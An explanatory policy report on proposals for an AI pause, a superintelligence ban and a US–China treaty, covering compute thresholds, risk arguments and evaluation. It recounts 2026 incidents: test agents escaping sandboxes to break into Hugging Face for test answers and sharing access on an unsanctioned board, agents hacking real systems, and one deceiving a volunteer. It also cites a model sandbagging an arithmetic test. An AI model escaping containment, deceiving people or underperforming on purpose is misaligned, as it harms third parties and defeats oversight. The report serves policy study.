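# A pause on AI development, a ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China: how each would work

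## The three proposals and the terms they use

In 2026, American politicians, AI researchers and some employees of AI companies pushed for three proposals to restrain the most capable AI systems: a temporary pause on advanced AI development, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks), and a treaty in which the United States and China would both accept limits. Supporters fear that companies are building powerful systems faster than anyone is learning to control them. Opponents fear losing the benefits of AI or falling behind China. None of the proposals was in force on 4 December 2026. Each would apply at a particular stage of building an AI system, so this report first explains how these systems are built.

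### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each is built around a neural network, which for a legislator's purposes is a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. These numbers start out random. Software feeds the network text and computer code, has it predict the next fragment (a "token", often part of a word), measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly in a way that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts well and has also learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of what people would call reasoning.

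All of this is multiplication and addition. Engineers call each such step on numbers with a fractional part a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over a whole training run is the model's training compute. A rule of thumb gives its size:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Two of the six operations go into the guess, and about four into working out the corrections. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP measure the total amount of work, like kilometres driven, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. A draft law that confused the two would regulate the wrong quantity.

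Training needs special chips. Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 800 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand would need about a month. Companies therefore put the chips in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and the fast links that let thousands of chips train one network together. Ten thousand H100s draw about seven megawatts, not counting cooling. Few firms in the world can make chips like these, so governments may be able to count them and control where they go. Export controls, meaning government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, depend on this being possible.

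After this first stage, the network can predict text but makes a poor assistant. The company then fine-tunes it by training it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result. Fine-tuning has usually taken far less compute than the first stage, though companies now use more for it than they once did. The finished model is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it or fine-tune it again. A rule that covered only the first training run would therefore leave much of the later improvement unrestricted.

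Companies kept buying compute because more of it kept producing better models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve, by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase in compute. Although these reductions were small, models further along the curve turned out to write usable software and pass professional exams, which smaller ones could not do, and nobody had a theory that predicted which abilities would arrive when. Capability tends strongly to rise with training compute, but the link is imperfect. Better methods let a later model match an earlier one on less compute, and a company can also gain capability by having a model compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

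### Superintelligence and automated AI research

Computers have beaten people at single tasks such as chess for decades, but superintelligence means surpassing people across a broad range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually refers to AI that roughly matches people across most tasks but does not necessarily surpass them. Neither term has an agreed test, so people can disagree about whether a system qualifies. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

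Some legislative definitions of superintelligence compare a system with human beings, and others consider the harm it could do. A 2025 Senate bill, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), also considers whether an AI could alter its own functions in ways that might get round human control. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). Official US texts that use "super intelligence" may therefore now refer to AI of any kind, including spam filters.

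Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of designing and training better AI systems. If each model builds a more capable successor, and the successor does the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Progress now depends partly on how many skilled researchers a company can hire. Once models do that work, the remaining limits are chips and the time experiments take, and developers could move quickly from a model that regulators accept to one they would forbid, though nobody knows how quickly. Politicians and companies have both proposed intervening at this point. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants a ban, told reporters that his bill targets recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who does not want a ban, suggested on 30 November that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model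 to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes his plan.

### What each proposal would stop

A pause is a temporary halt to some AI development, either for a fixed term, such as six months, or until a stated event, such as a regulator issuing safety rules. If it ends with an event, somebody needs the authority to declare that the event has happened, or the pause can continue for years. Companies usually stop training new models above some level of compute or capability, and sometimes also stop fine-tuning and releasing models that are not yet public. Products already on the market normally stay there. The burden falls on the few companies that train frontier models, and their customers mainly notice that the next version is late.

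A permanent ban is a prohibition with no condition for lifting it. It applies to a kind of system, no matter who builds it or when. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligent AI. Work on AI short of superintelligence may continue. A legislature can still repeal a permanent ban, and Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) that reversing the prohibition would require Congress to act again. A conditional ban is milder because it lasts only until stated conditions hold, such as scientific agreement that the technology is safe. In practice, it can look much like a pause with very demanding conditions for ending it.

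A treaty between the United States and China would bind the two governments, and each would have to control the companies on its own territory. The text would determine what stops. The parties might cap the compute used in any training run, forbid superintelligence outright, or promise only to exchange information. The text would also set how long the promises last and how a party may withdraw, and it would need to provide for verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. No such treaty exists, but in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks. The United States calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and China calls them the AI Dialogue.

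Each of these proposals could easily be adopted without the others. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would pause construction without banning superintelligence, and companies could go on training models in the data centres they already had. When any pause ends, a laboratory that satisfies the new rules may be free to develop superintelligence. A ban on its own could allow today's models and next year's, and never affect a company whose systems stay below the prohibited level.

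"Treaty" is an even looser term. Two governments could agree only to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and still let their laboratories work as fast as they liked. They could also sign a mutual pause without taking a position on superintelligence. Some people in the industry make their support for a domestic pause depend on what other countries do. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing as well, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Others leave out the treaty. When Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona set out what Democrats should do on their first day in control of Congress, she asked for a pause, regulation and a ban.

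### The bill that joins them

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines all three proposals. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI that broadly exceeds human cognition or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI, which in the House version generally means systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules in place. People who break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Because an act of Congress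 cannot bind Beijing, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls for the same purpose. Both versions are still in committee, the Senate's in Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House's in Oversight and Government Reform. As of 2 December, the Senate bill had not moved since September (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, but Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

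### Forerunners and camps

The demands have hardened over three and a half years.

- **March 2023.** More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, among them Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Failing that, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.
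- **October 2025.** The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised, asked for a conditional ban: no superintelligence before there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support.
- **July 2026.** Employees of AI companies published a letter of their own.

The permanent ban in the bill goes further than the 2025 statement, since no amount of scientific agreement would lift it.

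Companies had meanwhile written conditional pauses into their own policies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models or delay their release if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and Sanders's office cites comparable promises from OpenAI and Meta in 2025. His office also says that none of the three has done anything meaningful to keep these promises. That is a campaigner's judgement, and at least one later step is hard to reconcile with it. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend).

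Five camps recur in the debate. Campaigners want binding law. They include Sanders, Casar and some people inside the industry, such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher whose statement endorsing the bill appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The leading laboratories accept some regulation and a slower pace but not a prohibition. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, would raise the limits on AI's intelligence step by step as safety techniques improve. The US administration wants faster development and has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models in Executive Order 14409. It relies on a voluntary process, described in ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial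 Superintelligence Act*, through which developers share models with the government before release. Beijing has agreed to talk with Washington about AI risks. It has also endorsed US-backed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, if Forkast is right that all the G20 members did so. Sceptics doubt that superintelligence is near, that a regulator could recognise it in time, or that China would stop if the United States did.

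## Weighing the case for slowing down against its costs

A legislator has to decide whether slowing AI down is worth doing before choosing between a pause, a ban and a treaty. Supporters usually argue either that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, or only that nobody knows how dangerous it would be, which they think is reason enough to wait.

### Two arguments for delay

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make the first argument. They are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. In steps, their reasoning runs roughly like this:

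1. Developers grow an AI by training it. They do not design its inner workings, so they cannot specify what it will want.
2. Training leaves the system with preferences that differ from the ones its developers were aiming for.
3. A superintelligence with such preferences would come into conflict with people. It would not hate them, but they would be in its way.
4. It would win that conflict as easily as a chess program beats a grandmaster.

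*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome, the one that happens unless somebody finds a way to prevent it.

The conclusion depends on every step. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all of them together about a 41% chance. At 30% each, the combined chance is 0.8%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that anyone has settled enough to justify the book's confidence, and even the sympathetic essay *Book Review* weakens the claim to "everyone (probably) dies". Much of the dispute is about step 2, since today's chatbots mostly do what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers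 can correct a weak system's mistakes but would get no second try with a superintelligence.

The argument from uncertainty rests on weaker premises. It is that developers should wait until someone can show that the technology is safe, because nobody can show that the chance of catastrophe is small, extinction is irreversible, and a delay can always end later. Experts have badly misjudged dangerous technologies before. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout caused deaths. But a delay is not fully reversible either, because people die while waiting for the technology's benefits. Uncertainty alone also doesn't establish how long to wait, or whether waiting would reduce the uncertainty.

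### What the 2026 incidents add

Three sets of tests in 2026 produced some evidence from outside the laboratory for the first argument. In each, testers measured how well AI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, could attack computer systems.

The largest incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", began while the company was testing unreleased models. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products and ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. In July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped the sandboxes and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93%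 of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the only thing it weighed against this was the goal of solving its task. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating but wrongly believed that passing required more.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs, involving three models, in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows of one organisation's data and continued after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped once it concluded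 that its target was real.

The third set comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. Scientific American reports that the institute had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour on a real person without being instructed to. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

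The usual reply is that these incidents show badly configured tests and poor security. That reply is strong for Anthropic's three breaches, because the company had falsely told Claude that it had no internet access and had ordered it to break into something. Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no model pursuing a goal of its own. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and some of its prompts wrongly led agents to think that the task had no permitted solution. But other agents misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. None of AISI's agents escaped a sandbox, and the institute found no resulting harm.

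The reply works less well for OpenAI, whose agents had to get past the isolation before they could do anything else. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Some agents dropped their assigned tasks to collect access and passwords for the group. Security was certainly poor, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, also said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. Outsiders have checked only part of this story. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*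 (2026), but the behaviour had first appeared in May.

So the incidents support step 2, at least for present systems under permissive conditions. They are weak evidence for steps 3 and 4, because the agents were trying to pass a test, and ordinary people and alarms eventually stopped them. Before AISI had reported, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures do not make an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical. A legislator could accept all of this and still want only strict security rules for laboratories.

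### Reasons to doubt the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but only as fast as people and organisations could adopt them. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might escape. In slides under the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. That would leave time to notice and respond to harms, so the two researchers want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover. Their direct objection to the proposals here is that, if AI is normal, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse, partly by leaving the technology in fewer hands.

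The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, disputes six of their theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress. The Hugging Face attack also exposes a gap in the argument from slow adoption. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible, so the speed at which customers adopt new products made no difference.

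Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks making language models larger will not produce human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence, because a system trained to predict text has no proper model of the physical world and plans badly. He does expect machines to surpass people eventually, by other methods. If he is right, a pause on large language models would give up some of their benefits and prevent nothing, while a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice little for now because nobody would be close to breaking it.

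### What a year's delay costs

The strongest case against delay grants that the danger is real and counts the people who die in the meantime. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, roughly 0.75%. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would either kill everyone or prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. Waiting a year then saves lives on balance if

(1 − 0.0075) × (1 − risk after the wait) > 1 − risk now

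The left side is the share of people who survive both the year and the launch. For small risks, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75% of 8 billion people is the same 60 million. If the risk starts at 10%, the year of delay has to lower it to about 9.3%. If the risk starts below 0.75%, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it removes the danger entirely.

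This sum counts only people now alive, and including **future generations** would change it more than anything else. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a year's delay would harm them very little. If 100 billion people would otherwise live after us, and each counts as much as a living person, the break-even point falls from 0.75 to about 0.06 percentage points. Even this lower threshold does not justify waiting forever, because humanity faces other dangers that superintelligence might remove. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed those dangers against the risk from AI and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is an argument for not leaving the choice to them.

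If we count life-years instead of lives, the break-even point depends on how much longer superintelligence would let people live. Most people who die in a given year are old. If superintelligence gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point would fall to about 0.19 points. If it made everyone young again, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose as many future years as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.75.

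Delay also does less harm if superintelligence would prevent only some deaths. If it prevented a third of them, the break-even point would fall to 0.25 points, and slow clinical trials would lower it further. Weaker AI might also provide some of the same medical benefits during a pause. But superintelligence might make people richer and healthier as well as longer-lived, and each of these gains would make waiting more harmful.

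The calculation also requires knowing how much risk a year's delay would remove, and nobody does. That depends on what researchers do with the year and whether developers in China or elsewhere carry on. After the July attack, OpenAI delayed some training runs and tightened its isolation and monitoring, so a short delay can lead to better security. There is no comparable evidence that a delay would improve control of superintelligence.

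### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book did much to publicize the danger of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since 170,000 people now die every day. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40.

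He then lets the launch wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed share each year. The best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk at the start, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model favours launching at once. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results:

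| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense if the initial risk from AI is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk only a little, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

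In another version of the model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists because researchers can study the real system. The best time to pause is then after the system is built but before its general release. In one scenario, with AGI five years away and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If the decision-maker could also speed up the years before AGI, the best launch date would be 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy, but its results fit a short, late pause better than a halt today or a permanent ban.

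Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, so that people live 40 more years on average. The actual rate is 0.75%, so his assumption greatly overstates how many people would die in the first years of a delay. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using 0.75% in the same formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but the best delay is probably still well above 8 months.

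Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong also objected that living people care about their children and humanity's survival, that some outcomes, such as permanent servitude, would be worse than death, and that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such medical progress would justify a longer wait. He defends the paper's exclusive focus on living people as one part of a fuller moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

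A practical problem with the late pause is that it would leave a finished and very capable system inside a laboratory while researchers tested it. In one of the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face at that stage, while they were unreleased and still being tested.

### The power needed to enforce a halt

To stop AI development, a government has to find out who is doing it and punish them. Bostrom fears that the system built to do this could push the future in a totalitarian direction. If the law exempts national security, development may move from companies to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk that a small group uses AI to seize power. A strictly enforced worldwide halt would close that loophole but leave nowhere for development to continue, so a temporary halt could become permanent.

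Letting development continue also risks concentrating power. Some of the LessWrong commenters thought a few powerful people would probably get a superintelligence that obeyed them, and that nobody else could then resist. A company or state in that position would hold more power than any inspectorate. The fear of concentrated power is therefore a stronger argument against careless enforcement than against slowing down.

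The power a government needs to enforce a rule depends on what the rule covers. Today the government would mainly have to watch a few companies with enormous data centres. As better methods reduce the compute needed for the same capability, it would have to watch smaller firms and eventually, in the extreme case Bostrom describes, consumer hardware. A six-month pause would probably end before that mattered, but a permanent ban would have to cover more private computing with each improvement.

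## Deciding which AI systems a pause would cover

A pause has to apply to something that an inspector can measure and that a company can recognise before it breaks the law. "Advanced AI" is too vague. Legislators could instead regulate the compute used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, its release to customers, the use of AI to build better AI, or the construction of data centres. Construction comes long before training, and training comes months before release. A rule on construction therefore acts much earlier than a rule on release, but it is cruder, because by release there is a finished model that testers can examine.

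### Training compute

The main advantage of using compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. Engineers choose the size of the network and the amount of text, and the rule of thumb from the first section (6 × parameters × tokens) then gives the total. A regulator can check that total against the company's logs, and nobody has to agree on a definition of intelligence. Some draft treaties also set compute thresholds.

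The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act generally sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, which a secretary would adjust every year. The Standard reports that until the pause ended, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one that was not yet public. The count includes operations on whole numbers, so a developer could not get under the threshold by switching to that kind of arithmetic.

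The ban on modification would affect models that people already use. A company could go on selling its chatbot but could not retrain it to resist a newly discovered trick for extracting weapons advice. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which is above the threshold, so a university that fine-tuned its own copy on medical texts could break the same rule as a laboratory training a new frontier model. Legislators who want to avoid this would need an exception for safety repairs and small changes, and would then have to stop companies from passing off improvements as repairs.

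The EU AI Act attaches milder consequences to the same number. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk large enough to affect society as a whole. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, expects that a fine-tuned version will not count separately unless it significantly changes the risk. A company whose model is covered by mistake faces extra tests and paperwork in Europe but would have to stop work under the American bill, so the threshold needs to be more accurate in the bill.

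### What the line would catch today

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1×10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The bill's threshold is about half that amount. Epoch's latest count lists 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that might be. Seven American companies made 26 of the 33. The others came from Aramco in Saudi Arabia, Mistral in France, and ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China. The newest models in the count date from mid-2025, so the true number is now almost certainly higher.

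A pause at 10²⁵ would therefore stop the leading American laboratories from training successors to their main models or improving the current ones. They could still work on small models, since Epoch thinks "mini" versions such as OpenAI's o3-mini are probably below the threshold. The pause would also stop some work on video generators, which few people consider an extinction risk and which make up three of the 33 models.

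A line ten times higher would cover far fewer models. The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, in the text that AGORA reproduces, sets the line at 10²⁶ operations and lets a secretary propose a new definition. Epoch gives a compute figure for 25 of its 33 models, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10²⁶. But Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its slow scenario gives about 10 models and its fast scenario about 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower line of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

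Outsiders can't measure training compute precisely, so a prosecutor would need the developer's own records. When a company keeps its figures secret, Epoch often infers the compute from the model's test scores. For models whose compute is known, these estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2. Alibaba used 7.9×10²⁴ operations to train Qwen-2.5 72B, which is below the threshold, but Epoch's method gave 1.5×10²⁵, which is above it.

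### How better methods erode the line

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations and the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1×10²⁴. A developer could then legally build the kind of model the pause was meant to stop, using about a ninth of the chips. It could also train right up to the threshold and match a model that takes 9×10²⁵ operations today, more than four times the compute used to train GPT-4.

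Estimates of the real rate vary widely. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months, or 2.8 times a year, but their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year. The table shows how much compute would later be needed to match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations.

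| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 5.9×10²⁴ | 3.5×10²⁴ | 1.2×10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3×10²⁴ | 1.1×10²⁴ | 1.2×10²³ |
| 5.3 times | 1.9×10²⁴ | 3.6×10²³ | 1.3×10²² |

The threshold may lose its effect more slowly for small developers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured algorithmic progress appears only in large training runs. A pause might also slow research on new methods, because nobody could legally test them at full scale. But small experiments would remain legal, and many improvements start there.

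The yearly adjustment is meant to deal with erosion, but the statute must specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. If gains are threefold each year, the secretary would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds annually to hold capability where it is, and would have to supervise more and more developers. Epoch AI, considering how many models a regulator can handle, concluded that either the threshold must rise or the regulator must cope with a large number of models. Raising the threshold makes sense for a licensing system that concentrates on the frontier, but during a pause it would permit the work the law was meant to stop. If the statute said only "adjust", a secretary who disliked the pause could multiply the threshold by ten and exempt most of the industry without a vote in Congress.

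### Gains that the compute count misses

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek built R1 by fine-tuning an ordinary language model, V3, on problems with checkable answers. By the rule of thumb, V3 took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations to train, a third of the bill's threshold. DeepSeek said the fine-tuning cost about $294,000 in computing, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. On mathematics and programming tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI believes took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

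Part of R1's strength comes from this reasoning at the time of use, which does not count towards the training total. A developer can therefore stay under the training limit and recover some of the lost capability by letting the model reason for longer. This is expensive when millions of people use the model, but less of an obstacle for a laboratory that wants to run a few hundred copies as very good AI researchers.

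DeepSeek also used **distillation**, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. It fine-tuned several small published models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. The small model gets the benefit of the large one's training without repeating it. A law could add the large model's training compute to the small model's, but a developer that collects AI-written answers from the internet may not know which model wrote them or how much compute was used to train that model.

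The bill's ban on fine-tuning would not close these gaps, because it applies only to systems that are already above the threshold. A lower threshold would cover more of the systems the bill now misses, but it would also cover many harmless models.

### Testing what a model can do

Tests measure the abilities people worry about, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. A pause based on tests could cover an efficient model like R1 and exempt a video generator. The bill would use tests alongside the compute threshold. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement, the new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting a shutdown command.

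Few organisations can do this testing well. It requires access to the model, preferably with its safety filters off, and people who know how to attack a network or make a pathogen. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's plan of 30 November would put independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" and let the government block models that fail.

Timing is a harder problem, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks before training starts, but they would partly be guessing what the model will be able to do. A law could require developers to test copies saved during training and to stop if a copy fails. But it would be unfair to imprison someone for starting a run that later produced a forbidden ability.

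A model that passes a safety test may also still have the dangerous ability being tested. The testers may not have found the right instructions, and another team with better tools or a little fine-tuning may succeed. A model can also underperform on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly on arithmetic when it had read that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. A developer can also train a model to fail the questions in a known test while leaving similar abilities intact. Even if the tests were reliable, someone would have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much.

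Compute thresholds and tests work better together. A compute threshold can determine which developers must report a training run and submit the model for testing, and the test results can determine which developers must stop. The reporting threshold should then be far below the bill's 10²⁵ operations, because a model below the threshold may never be tested. A low threshold does little harm if developers who cross it only have to fill in a form and hand over the model for testing.

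### Release to the public

A halt on new releases is the easiest kind of pause to check, since a product that millions of people can use is hard to hide. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act relies mainly on controlling releases. It would require developers of covered systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment, and the U.S. Senate text sets fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the stricter Sanders-Casar bill would require authorisation to develop a qualifying model as well as approval to deploy it.

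Stopping releases keeps new models away from criminals and careless customers. It matters most for models with published weights, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. But laboratories could keep training models, and unreleased models can also do harm. In July, agents running unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. A company could also use an unreleased model to write the software for its successor, or give selected partners a "preview" and deny that this was a release. To prevent that, the law would have to count use inside the company as deployment. Amodei's plan does so by requiring a risk assessment before internal use.

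### AI that builds AI

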